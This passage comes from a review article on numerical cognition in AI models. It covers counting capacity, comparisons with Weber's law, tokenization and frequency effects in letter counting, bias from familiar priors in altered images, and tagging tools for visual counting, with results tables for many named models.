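A counter can also store its total externally. Boni and colleagues describe Australian children whose languages have no words for high exact numbers. These children did as well as English-speaking children on some exact number tasks, using spatial strategies that the English speakers rarely used.

*Targeted Retrieval* tested whether a model keeps track of its progress when it writes a list without numbers. Researchers replaced the hidden states for one item, such as the fifth, with those for the next. A model that follows the transplanted states should then write the seventh item instead of the sixth. Qwen3-8B did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma-4-E4B in 21 of 30. When the researchers put back each item's own states as a control, Qwen skipped ahead in none of the trials and Gemma in two. The models evidently use an internal record of where they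 are. But the transplanted states also contain the contents of the item, so the models may be tracking which item they last wrote rather than how many they have written.

### Counting objects in pictures

Models that answer questions about pictures allow a closer comparison with human estimation. In *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025) gave several such models images of one to ten apples, people, butterflies, dots or clip-art objects on a white background. They compared the answers with those of an ideal human estimator that is exact up to four and has a Weber fraction of 0.15 above that.

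They recorded how often each model gave each answer for each number. In the table, both kinds of match are correlations between these answer patterns. The last column gives the lowest correlation found between different kinds of object.

| Model | Correct | Match with ideal estimator | Lowest match between kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 89% | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4V | 74% | 0.92 | 0.87 |
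| Gemini Pro | 60% | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA | 37% | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| BLIP-2 | 29% | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| ViLT | 28% | 0.67 | 0.04 |

A correlation of 0.9 with the ideal estimator is only modest evidence that a model estimates as people do, because a perfect counter would score about 0.8 on the same measure. The counter would score that high because it and the estimator both give exact answers up to four, and the estimator's answers for larger sets centre on the right number.

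Testolin and colleagues conclude that current models cannot count at all, since reliable answers up to four could come from subitizing. This is reasonable for the weaker models but underestimates Qwen. The ideal estimator would get about 36% of sets of five to ten right. To reach 89% overall, Qwen must have got at least 82% of them right, which would require a Weber fraction of about 0.05. Qwen may be an unusually precise estimator, or it may find the number in some other way. Testolin and colleagues note that all the models answered in a single step, so these results don't show what a model could do if it went through the objects one at a time.

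The weaker models' errors depended heavily on the kind of object. LLaVA overestimated the number of people and underestimated the number of butterflies. ViLT and BLIP-2 often repeated one answer, such as 4 or 6, and they made mistakes even with one or two objects. Gemini Pro gave answers that were too low for every kind of object except the clip-art, where they were too high. This dependence on the kind of object clearly differs from the human number sense, which produces a similar pattern of answers for all kinds.

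The accuracy of more capable models depends less on the kind of object. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 10,800 pictures of up to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures. Accuracy varied widely between models, but the kind of object made almost no difference. The four best models were right about 95% of the time for 1 to 4 objects, 86% for 5 to 18 and 52% for 29 to 100. For more than 50 objects, all seven models gave answers that were too low on average.

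These models had to choose from the twelve numbers in the test, and the larger options were about 45% apart. An estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.15 that chose the nearest option would be right about 80% of the time for 5 to 18 objects and 83% for 29 to 100. The score of 86% therefore doesn't require counting. But the fall to 52% doesn't fit Weber's law, since the ratio between options stays roughly the same and they should be about equally easy to tell apart. Relative error also rose from 0.04 to 0.17 between these two ranges, while an estimator's should stay about the same.

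The kind of item can also affect counting in text. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) reports that accuracy at counting list items depends on what the items mean, even when the list has clear separators and no duplicates. GPT-4.1 and Llama each wrote too few copies of the word "under" in Hou and colleagues' study, which found few explicit production errors. Two errors are not enough to show that the word's meaning was responsible.

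Testolin and colleagues also asked image generators to draw a given number of objects. The best of them, FLUX, drew the right number 44% of the time. FLUX and DALL-E 2 sometimes arranged the wrong number of dots in the shape of the requested numeral, so asking for eight dots could produce a figure 8. This mistake, which no human estimator would make, suggests that the models sometimes confuse a number with its symbol.

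Their training data may be part of the problem. In two large collections of captioned pictures, Testolin and colleagues found that number words became much rarer as the numbers increased, although round numbers such as 20 and 30 remained relatively common. Some captions also gave numbers that did not match the picture.

### The spacing of written numerals

Estimation could follow Weber's law in two ways. A system could represent numbers at equal intervals, with noise that grows in proportion to the number. Or it could represent them on a logarithmic scale, where 50 and 100 are as far apart as 1 and 2, with the same noise everywhere.

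*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested for logarithmic spacing in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models read numerals from 1 to 1,000 in short sentences, so the study concerns how they represent a number they have read, not how they find the number of items in a set. In all three, a logarithmic scale fitted the distances between hidden states better than a linear one. At the best layers in Llama, the logarithmic scale explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for the linear scale.

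*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) describes earlier work by Shah and colleagues that also found human-like effects of distance and ratio. Changes in digit count make these effects harder to interpret, because 9 and 10 look more different in writing than 8 and 9. Cacioli found that digit count affected the spacing, but much less than the size of the number did.

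The three models behaved differently despite their similar spacing. Cacioli asked them to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The Weber fractions were 0.20 for Llama, 0.18 for Qwen and 0.53 for Mistral. The values for Llama and Qwen are within the human range, but both are very uncertain. Mistral's answers depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio.

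Llama's scores also follow a different curve from an estimator's. An estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.20 should be right about 57% of the time when one number is 5% larger than the other, and almost always when one is three times as large as the other. Llama was right 75% of the time in the first case and 89% in the second. A model's Weber fraction can therefore be close to a human's even when its pattern of errors is not much like a human's.

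*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) also reports an effect of ratio. After seeing 8,192 examples, a model chose the larger of two three-digit numerals 97% of the time when one was half the other, but 68% when they differed by a fifteenth. People are also slower to compare written digits that are close in value, although they know exactly what the digits mean. An effect of ratio on numerals therefore doesn't show that a system can only estimate the sizes of sets.

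Cacioli also changed the hidden states along the direction that represents size, to test whether the models use it when they compare numbers. In Llama, this had little effect at the layer where the logarithmic spacing was clearest. The effect was stronger at an early layer, but still changed the probability of an answer by only 2.8 percentage points. A human-like arrangement of numbers inside a model may therefore contribute little to its answers.

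### Noise that shrinks

In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), Cacioli measured how much the hidden states for a numeral varied across five sentences. Cacioli predicts that scalar variability would make this spread proportional to $n^\alpha$ with $\alpha = 1$, where $n$ is the number. Along the direction that represents size, the average exponent was about −0.19 in the instruction-tuned version of Llama, −0.21 in Mistral and −0.09 in the base version of Llama. With an exponent of −0.19, the spread at 1,000 is about a quarter of the spread at 1. Cacioli concludes that training on text gives models the spacing of a biological number sense but not its noise.

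The prediction of $\alpha = 1$ is appropriate only if the numbers are evenly spaced, and Cacioli's own results show that they are not. Suppose the position along this direction is $x = \log n$. A small error in $x$ then causes an error about $n$ times as large in the number itself:

$$\sigma_n \approx n\,\sigma_x \propto n^{1+\alpha}.$$

Constant noise in the hidden states would therefore produce scalar variability in the estimates. If the noise instead shrinks with an exponent of −0.19, the spread of the estimates would grow as $n^{0.81}$, close to the exponent of 0.85 that Testolin and McClelland found for adults comparing sets of dots. The 0.81 is rough because the positions fit a logarithmic scale only approximately, but the shrinking spread in the hidden states departs less from human estimation than it seems to.

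The spread between sentences may not be noise. Cacioli acknowledges that it is only a proxy, and found that it correlated strongly with how common each number is in text. Small numbers appear in more varied contexts, which may be why their hidden states differ more from sentence to sentence. After Cacioli subtracted the average effect of each sentence, the exponent was almost zero.

*Targeted Retrieval* provides similar measurements for sets of items. When two models answered immediately, the hidden states for neighbouring counts became harder to tell apart as the number of records rose from one to ten. Relative to the distance between neighbouring counts, the spread was about eight times as large at the top of this range as at the bottom. Most of the increase came from the counts moving closer together. A logarithmic scale with constant noise predicts an increase of about four and a half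 times, which is just below the uncertainty range for Qwen3-8B and just inside it for Gemma-4-E4B.

### Why errors rule out more than they prove

Language models share several features with human estimators. Many are most accurate with very small sets and make larger errors with larger ones. Their codes for written numbers are compressed, and some compare two numerals less accurately when the ratio between them is close to one. But none of these studies found the most specific sign of human estimation, a constant coefficient of variation, in a language model's answers about sets. Some of the weaker models also lack the human ability to judge number in much the same way whatever the objects are.

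Even a constant coefficient of variation would not identify the mechanism, because a noisy accumulator, a logarithmic scale with constant noise, and a count stored as a share of attention could all produce one that is constant or nearly constant.

A model's errors, or lack of errors, can rule out a mechanism that would be very unlikely to produce them. GPT-5 made no errors on rows of varied items, even when it wasn't told to count. If an estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.15 rounded to the nearest ten and was given one row of each length from 10 to 100, it would get them all right less than once in a thousand attempts. GPT-5's accuracy is strong evidence against human-like estimation, but it could have found the exact number by counting in its working or in some other way.

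Ruling out a mechanism also requires assumptions about how it produces its answers. A tester who doesn't allow for rounding might reject estimation after seeing a model get half the rows of 50 right, although an estimator that prefers round numbers would do just as well. These assumptions matter less when the answers are far too precise for any plausible estimator. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), three models returned the exact count more than half the time for sequences of up to 89, 115 and 352 items. An estimator answering to the nearest whole number would need a Weber fraction below 0.01 to match even the 89-item result.

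## Counting until failure in deployed language models

Testers can learn more from a model's errors if they keep lengthening the input until the model fails. Tianxiang Dai and Jonathan Fan of Stanford University did this with 205 language models for *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They gave each model a row of identical letters, such as "a, a, a", and asked for the count as a single number. They started with one letter and added one at a time, up to a limit of 3,000. The models had no access to tools, so they could not count by running a program.

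### Measuring counting capacity

Dai and Fan define a model's *counting capacity* as the length up to which it returns the exact count more often than not. The length of the first error would be a poor measure, because in 284 of 296 scans the model gave exact answers at longer lengths after its first mistake. (There are more scans than models because many models have a reasoning mode, and the researchers scanned them with it on and off.)

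To find the capacity, they try every possible cut in the record of right and wrong answers. Suppose that $n_1$ of the tested lengths are at or below the cut and the model got $c_1$ of them right, while $n_2$ are above it and the model got $c_2$ right. The rates of exact answers are $p_1 = c_1/n_1$ and $p_2 = c_2/n_2$. The best cut maximises

$$\ell = c_1\ln p_1 + (n_1-c_1)\ln(1-p_1) + c_2\ln p_2 + (n_2-c_2)\ln(1-p_2),$$

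with $p_1$ above one half and $p_2$ below it. They accept the cut only if $\ell$ exceeds the value for a single rate by more than $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of lengths tested. For example, if a model gets 48 of the first 50 lengths right and 2 of the next 50, then $\ell$ is about −16.8 with a cut at 50 and −69.3 with a single rate. The difference of 52.5 is far above $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$.

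Some scans ended because the model reached its output limit, so they give only a lower bound on its capacity. In every scan that ended in a wrong answer, the model lost count well before 3,000. The median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on.

Counting capacity has grown slowly. The median was 35 for the four models from 2023 and 56 for the models from 2026, while the longest input that a typical model accepts grew about 80-fold. Newer models sometimes do worse than older ones in the same family. Claude Opus 4.6 could count about 620 letters, but Opus 4.7 could count only about 157.

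Two scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, but the pattern of errors is stable enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan scanned a reseller that offered models under the names Claude, GPT and Grok. The models listed as Claude all had capacities of 460 to 480 and made the same off-by-one errors at the same lengths, while those listed as GPT or Grok all had capacities of 44 to 46. The operator later confirmed that only two models were behind all these names.

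### An abrupt fall

A capacity of 50 is much too high for a human-like estimator. But a counter that skips about 1.4% of items would also have a capacity of about 50, so capacity alone can't distinguish a bounded counter from one that makes occasional errors.

How steeply accuracy falls is more informative. If a counter handles each item correctly with probability $q$, its accuracy at length $n$ is $q^n$. Its capacity, the length at which accuracy reaches one half, is $\ln 2/\ln(1/q)$ items, and accuracy falls from 80% to 20% over $\ln 4/\ln(1/q)$ items. The fall is therefore twice as long as the capacity, however rare the errors are. Dai and Fan rescanned ten models five times each and could measure the fall in nine of them.

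| Mechanism | Counting capacity | Length of the fall from 80% to 20%, relative to capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator, $w = 0.15$ | 4 | 2.1 |
| Counter, 1% slips | 68 | 2.0 |
| Count stored as a share of attention, noise of fixed size | Depends on the noise | 0.9 |
| Bounded counter, limit 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Nine language models | 92 to 352 | 0.05 to 0.43, median 0.1 |

The models' accuracy falls much too suddenly to result from human-like estimation or from independent slips at a constant rate. It most resembles the accuracy of a bounded counter.

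*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, in its first version from May 2026, argued that models use a finite number of internal states, like a person counting on their fingers, and start guessing when these run out. It pointed out that a continuous approximation should produce errors that grow smoothly.

Slightly uneven steps, like those of the LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained, can cause a sudden fall in accuracy even without a finite set of states. A network that adds 0.99 for every item and rounds the total is exact up to 49 items, one item short from 51 to 149, and two short from 151 to 249. Language models make many small errors, but also much larger ones that this kind of drift can't explain.

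The current version of the work drops the comparison with fingers. Dai and Fan now hypothesize that counting measures "task modeling", the ability to keep a running summary that changes at every step and isn't recorded in any single piece of the text.

### Errors of exactly one hundred

Models make two unusual kinds of error when a sequence exceeds their counting capacity. Some answers are off by a round amount, often 50 or 100. In other cases, the model gives the same round number for sequences of many different lengths. In the May version, the most common wrong answer was 500.

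Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash often undercounted by exactly 100. In one scan, it gave 56 answers beyond its capacity, of which 47 were wrong, and 32 of those were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was right in 49 of the 56. When Dai and Fan asked for only the last digit, Gemini was right for 233 of 240 lengths up to 479, well past its capacity for full counts.

This doesn't fit any of the three simple mechanisms. An estimator that is off by about a hundred would get the last digit right only by chance, and so would a bounded counter that stops at its limit. A counter that skips single items would rarely miss exactly a hundred. Gemini may be counting in blocks and losing track of the number of blocks, as GPT-4.1 did when it marked off six groups of ten and reported seven.

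The error could also arise when the model writes a three-digit number. To check, Dai and Fan asked for the answer in English words or as separate digits. Gemini was still exactly 100 short in 31 of 62 errors with words and 42 of 58 with separate digits, so the final number format is not the cause. But Gemini writes a median of 1,800 tokens of reasoning before it answers, and the error could arise there. Gemma 4 26B, which answered immediately, made a similar error, with 11 of its 49 wrong answers exactly ten too low.

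### Other symbols and separators

One of Gelman and Gallistel's counting principles is that a counter can count items of any kind. A model that follows it should have the same capacity for a's as for b's, and the separator shouldn't change that capacity. Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator. The table gives some of the capacities they found.

| Model | a, commas | aa, commas | α, commas | 汉, commas | a, spaces | a, section signs (§) |
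|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 428 | 96 | 53 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 293 | 289 | 214 | 217 | 349 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 137 | 132 | 72 | 45 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 84 | 69 | 42 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55 | 5 | 59 | 65 | 50 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

Claude Sonnet 5's failure point fell from 89 to 19 when section signs replaced the commas. This drop is far larger than the usual difference between two scans and is strong evidence that the model's counting depends on how the items look. A simple inability to recognise section signs would not explain the drop, because the model would then also fail on short rows.

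The number of tokens doesn't explain these changes either. For one model, section signs added only a tenth of a token per item but cut its capacity by three quarters. Across the 16 models, tokens per item accounted for about 1% of the variation within each model.

Dai and Fan also analyzed the variation in capacity on a logarithmic scale, so that a doubling has the same weight at any size. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation, and the average effect of the symbol and separator for 6%. The remaining 18% combines random variation between scans with effects that a particular symbol or separator has only on particular models.

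The 77% shows that the models differ greatly in how far they can count and rank in mostly the same order when the symbols change, but it is not evidence that any of them counts abstract items. The share is large partly because the 16 models' median capacities range from 12 to 295. Among six open models with more similar capacities, the model accounted for 39% and the symbol and separator for 30%. The changes within each row of the table are better evidence about abstract counting than the average over all rows.

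All these rows contain only one kind of item, so a model could pass by measuring the length of the row. Dai and Fan also tested rows that mixed the counted item with others. When the six open models answered immediately, they were right only 10% to 48% of the time, even for numbers they could count reliably in uniform rows. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reasons before answering, did much better, counting up to 326 copies of one digit scattered among other digits. The length of those rows gave no information about the answer, so the model can't have relied on length alone.

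### Reasoning on and off

Dai and Fan tested whether written reasoning, which lets a model keep a running total in the text, helps it count further. Across 77 models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, even though the models typically produced 224 times as much text with reasoning on.

Some models did change a lot, with seven gaining more than half their capacity and two losing more than a third. DeepSeek V3.2's capacity rose from 12 items to at least 70. In 16 of the pairs, the reasoning model reached its length limit before giving enough wrong answers to determine its capacity. When the researchers quadrupled the limit for these models, the median change across all 77 pairs rose to only one item.

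Switching reasoning off doesn't always stop a model from writing out its count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to reply with only a number, but about half of its replies contained more. In a later test with reasoning off, it wrote out its counting in 400 of 460 replies. For models like this, comparing results with reasoning on and off may mean comparing two ways of counting in writing, which would make the effect of written working look smaller than it is.

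The models that fail to count long rows can still carry out long procedures. Dai and Fan gave Claude Sonnet 5, whose counting capacity is 89, a starting number and a list of amounts to add or subtract. It was right for every list they tried, up to 320 changes. It also copied rows of identical letters exactly, up to 448 letters. Its failure to count 90 letters is therefore unlikely to come from an inability to update a total or read the row.

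Dai and Fan suggest that the problem is keeping track of position. Each line in a list of changes has different text, so the model can refer back to the line it has reached. In a row of identical letters, nothing connects a written "57" to the fifty-seventh letter. A person could solve this by crossing out each letter, but a model can't mark its input.

They also tested whether other tasks interfere with counting, as verbal tasks do in people. Claude Sonnet 5 lost a third of its capacity when it also had to follow a chain of links between words. This happened in all five scans, while control tasks of the same length had little effect. But most of the other combinations showed no clear interference beyond the controls, so there is little evidence that counting draws on a general store of memory.

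### Letters inside words

Language models became known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Many people blame tokenization, since GPT-4o receives the word as "st", "raw" and "berry". A model could have a sound counting procedure and still fail because it doesn't receive the individual letters.

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, asked eight models to count every letter in 10,000 English words. The best model, GPT-4o, made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the others made mistakes in more than half. Word frequency had almost no effect on the error rate. The models made more errors on words with more repeated letters, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.72.

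To test the effect of tokens, Fu and colleagues looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. Models made about as many errors when both copies were in the same token as when they were in different tokens. The models also rarely missed a letter that occurred once or reported one that was absent. Fu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the letters and that the main problem is counting them.

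A simple heuristic could produce the same results. Most letters in a word occur only once, so a model that answers "one" for every letter it detects will usually be right. It will fail on every double letter, whether or not both copies are in the same token. Most of the wrong answers for repeated letters were indeed too low. Fu and colleagues mention this possible explanation, which would mean that the models often don't count the letters at all.

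Changing the tokens is a more direct test than comparing words. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) tested GPT-4o mini on random strings of a's and b's in four formats. In the last format, quotation marks and commas made each letter a separate token. The table gives the model's accuracy at counting the a's, with each figure based on 1,000 strings.

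| Format | 10–20 letters, no working | 10–20 letters, with working | 30–40 letters, no working | 30–40 letters, with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken string | 30% | 46% | 6% | 2% |
| Spaces between letters | 46% | 58% | 8% | 11% |
| Commas between letters | 56% | 55% | 10% | 28% |
| Each letter a separate token | 51% | 97% | 8% | 56% |

When the letters were separated and the model wrote out its working, its accuracy on short strings rose to 97%. The model must therefore have had a usable procedure that it could not apply to unbroken strings. Separating the letters helped much less when the model had to answer immediately, so tokenization was not the only obstacle.

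Even with both obstacles removed, the model did not count longer strings reliably. If it made independent errors at a constant rate per letter, 97% accuracy at about 15 letters would imply about 93% at 35. Its accuracy at 30 to 40 letters was 56%, so the error rate must have risen as the strings grew.

Other studies disagree about how much tokenization matters. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, forced models to read a word as separate characters and found that this did not help, although the unusual format may have caused difficulty. *CharBench* (2025) reports that the way a word splits into tokens is only weakly related to counting errors, while the word's length and the true count matter more. But Hou, Hu and Zhang, in *SubTokenTest*, attribute letter-counting failures to tokenization.

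Part of the disagreement may come from how the models had to answer. Fu and colleagues told their models to give the counts without explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that separating the letters helped less when models answered this way. Tokens may limit accuracy mainly when a model is otherwise able to go through the letters one at a time.

A model can also represent the right number internally and still give a wrong answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, find letter counts in a model's early layers that later layers suppress, which would mean that the model fails at outputting the count rather than at computing it.

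### Answers drawn toward common numbers

Some numbers appear in text far more often than others, as 30 does compared with 29. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that a model trained to predict text should favour common numbers even when the task has only one right answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on lists of 1 to 100 letters or words, with 30 lists of each length.

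Larger numbers are usually rarer in text, so the team had to separate the effect of frequency from that of size. When GPT-4 counted letters, its accuracy correlated more strongly with a number's frequency (0.88) than with its size (0.76). The team then compared accuracy on numbers at least twice as common as their neighbours with accuracy on those neighbours, which were one or two away, so that the average size stayed the same. Both models were much more accurate for the common numbers. In one example, GPT-4 answered 30 both for a list of 30 letters and for a list of 29.

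A model could produce this pattern by combining an uncertain estimate with its knowledge of which numbers are common. Suppose it can't tell a list of 29 items from a list of 30. If 30 is ten times as common, its best guess is 30 for both lists, so it scores 100% on lists of 30 and zero on lists of 29. A correct answer of 30 is then weak evidence of counting, just as Pfungst gave little weight to a correct 3 from Clever Hans.

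The frequency effect shows that the model had no reliable exact count for those lists, because a model with an exact count would not have to guess. It doesn't show whether the procedure is missing or the input is blocked, since either could leave a model uncertain. The newer models that Dai and Fan tested almost always gave exact answers below their capacity, whether or not the number was common. Round numbers became dominant mainly above that capacity. A preference for round answers is therefore a sign that a model no longer has an exact count.

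### Pictures that contradict familiar facts

A model can also give the right number by recognising what it sees, just as a person can know how many legs a dog has without counting them. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures to test whether models do this. They used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and removed by hand any picture in which the extra leg was unclear. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards.

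The five models they tested were right for every unaltered picture. For animals with an extra leg, their average accuracy was 2%.

| Altered pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Legs on an animal | 2% |
| Rows or columns on a game board | 2% |
| Parts of a logo | 6% |
| Stars or stripes on a flag | 9% |
| Pieces on a chessboard | 26% |

Across all the tasks, including some optical illusions, 76% of answers matched what the researchers had predicted from familiar facts or patterns. The perfect score on normal pictures is therefore no evidence that the models counted, since a lookup table of animals and their usual number of legs would score just as well.

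The numbers in the leg test were too small for limited counting capacity to explain the failure. Loss of visual information is also unlikely to explain most of it. Vo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple model that reads one quantity from a network's hidden states, on the part of a model that processes images, and it identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. The five main models can't be probed this way, so the probe must have used others, but the result shows that the necessary information can survive the first stage of processing.

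When the team removed or changed the picture's background, average accuracy across all tasks rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%. Adding the subject's name to the picture made the models less accurate. Both results suggest that recognising the subject triggers the familiar answer, even when the model could find the right one.

Such shortcuts can also arise without familiar facts. Another test used grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one altered cell. Models were right about that cell 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers matched the pattern. These grids were new, so the models must have picked up the pattern from the picture itself.

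People did better than the models, but with limited time they scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the changes were easy to miss. Asking models to check their answers or to rely only on the picture helped very little. On some of the questions, longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40%, but beyond that point accuracy fell as reasoning got longer. OpenAI's o3 often answered without reasoning, which is consistent with recalling a fact instead of examining the picture. GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later, made similar mistakes.

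*CounterCount* (2026) also studies how prior knowledge biases how models count the parts of familiar things. Vo and colleagues found that showing a model examples of altered animals in the prompt did not help, and some models questioned whether the examples were valid. But the newer *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that examples can help models overcome this bias, including with altered numbers of legs. If examples do help, the models already had a way to find the right number and were not using it.

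Making these pictures is difficult because image generators may have the same bias. In the 2026 study, the researchers accepted only 110 of 302 pictures made for the counting task, compared with 120 of 135 for a task about colour, although some of the rejected ones were just unclear. The choice of examples also matters because a model that sees only animals with one extra leg could learn to add one to the familiar number. Including normal animals and varying the number of extra or missing legs would expose that shortcut.

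## Written working and marks as a record of how a model counts

When a model writes out its working or marks the items in a picture, researchers can check its steps against the counting principles. They can see whether it gave every item exactly one number and whether its answer matches the last number it reached, which they can't tell from the answer alone. But even a record that passes both checks is good evidence of how the model counts only if the answer depends on that record, and researchers have to test this separately.

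### Numbered tags on pictures

In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models a tool for marking what they count. The model writes the coordinates of one or more points, and a program draws a numbered tag at each. The model then receives the tagged picture and can add more tags or answer. The program can't recognise objects, so the model has to find them itself. The test set had 682 pictures: 302 of dots and simple shapes, 200 photographs of 8 to 80 objects, and 180 photographs of 2 to 10 objects. Most of the models were tested on only some of these pictures.

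For the dots and the more crowded photographs, the team knew where every object was. They matched tags to objects, with at most one tag per object and a limit on the distance between them, and scored the result:

- *On target*: a tag matched to an object.
- *Duplicate*: an extra tag close to an object that already has one.
- *Phantom*: a tag that isn't close to any object.
- *Omission*: an object with no matching tag.

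Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 46 tags on a photograph of 46 logs and correctly answered 46. But one tag was a duplicate and another wasn't on a log, so two logs had no tag. The errors cancelled out, so nobody could have detected them from the answer alone.

The team also measured how many dots each model could count without tags. In the table, the exact range is the largest number up to which a smoothed accuracy curve stays at 80% or higher. Tagging errors are given per 100 objects.

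| Model | Exact range without tags | Omissions | Duplicates | Phantoms | Answer equals number of tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 15 | 1 | 13 | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 22 | 1 | 22 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 78 | 8 | 55 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 28 | 4 | 21 | 89% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 79 | 2 | 32 | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 31 | 30 | 86 | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 47 | 11 | 45 | 95% |
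| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 47 | 10 | 100 | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 69 | 3 | 53 | 93% |

The ranges run from 3 to 150 dots, but some are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 3 to 20 dots for Grok 4.20 and 50 to 200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some models also used hidden reasoning before answering, though the Qwen models did not. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used 480 hidden reasoning tokens per picture, and over 3,000 for 150 dots, so its range doesn't show how many dots it can count without reasoning first.

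A single badly aimed tag can count as both a phantom and an omission, so GPT-5 mini's high omission rate may come more from poor aim than from losing its place. In crowded photographs, models that point precisely erred mainly by skipping objects. Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects in these photographs and tagged only about 4 twice.

Tagging revealed a lot about the models' procedures but mostly didn't make them more accurate. Across nine models and three kinds of picture, accuracy rose reliably in 2 of 27 comparisons and fell reliably in 4. In the other 21, the difference could have been due to chance. Flash-Lite improved from 36% to 50% on dots, and Qwen3-VL-32B from 66% to 79% on photographs of a few objects. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 48% to 18% on dots. Models usually did at least as well when they listed coordinates and never saw the tags.

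Prompting a model to check its tags could lower its accuracy. Flash-Lite was right 40% of the time with a reminder to look for objects it had missed or counted twice, and 46% without it. With the reminder, it more often gave a total larger than the number of tags it had placed, and those larger totals were usually wrong.

### Reversing the order

To test the principle of order irrelevance, Jia and colleagues told four models to tag the dots in 68 pictures from top left to bottom right, and then in the reverse order. Models don't always repeat their answers, so the team ran each order twice for comparison.

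| Model | Same answer when repeating an order | Same answer when reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% | 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40% | 24% |

Part of this effect arises because the reverse order is harder for models. It lowered Flash-Lite's accuracy from 60% to 47%. The team therefore turned the pictures upside down, so that a model tagging in the usual reading order would reach the dots in reverse. Turning the pictures still changed Flash-Lite's answer about 10 percentage points more often than repeating the task did, and Qwen3-VL-8B's about 35 points more often. The result for Gemini 3.7 Flash is less informative because that model was right more than 90% of the time in both orders, and two right answers always agree.

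### Secretly changing the tags

A model could estimate the number first and then draw that many tags, so that the tags only illustrate its answer. Jia and colleagues tested this after the model's first attempt by removing a correct tag or adding one to an object the model had missed, renumbering the rest and returning the picture without mentioning the change. A model that had already settled on an estimate should answer with the number of tags it originally placed, while one that relies on the tags should answer with the number now visible, or find the untagged object and tag it.

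The table combines the results for dots and crowded photographs.

| Model | Restored a removed tag | Answer matched visible tags after removal | Answer matched visible tags after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84% | 84% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33% | 79% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30% | 99% | 99% |

After a removal, the two Gemini models and Qwen3-VL-8B almost never answered with the number of tags they had placed. This is good evidence that their answers depended on the tags. But a model can match the visible tags without counting them. The program numbers the tags and gives the model the latest number, so the model can repeat it, much as a child can answer "How many?" with the last word of a count. Qwen3-VL-8B matched the visible tags almost every time, although it normally left nearly half the objects untagged.

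Even a model that points well may not rely on its tags in every version of the task. When the team allowed only one tag per step, Gemini 3.7 Flash left 68% of the dots untagged but still got 85% of the pictures right, so it must have found at least some of the totals another way. It had got all of the same pictures right without any tags.

### Splitting a list and adding the parts

Written working can also divide a count into groups. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests five models on counting lists of one repeated word, such as "apple, apple, apple". Some lists were plain, and others were divided by vertical bars into groups small enough for the model to count reliably. The groups had 6 to 9 items for the three smaller models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models either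 gave only the total or worked step by step. For a divided list, working step by step meant writing a subtotal for each group and adding the subtotals.

The table gives the accuracy for the longest lists each model received.

| Model and list length | Plain, total only | Plain, with steps | Divided, total only | Divided, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
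| Llama 3 8B, 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

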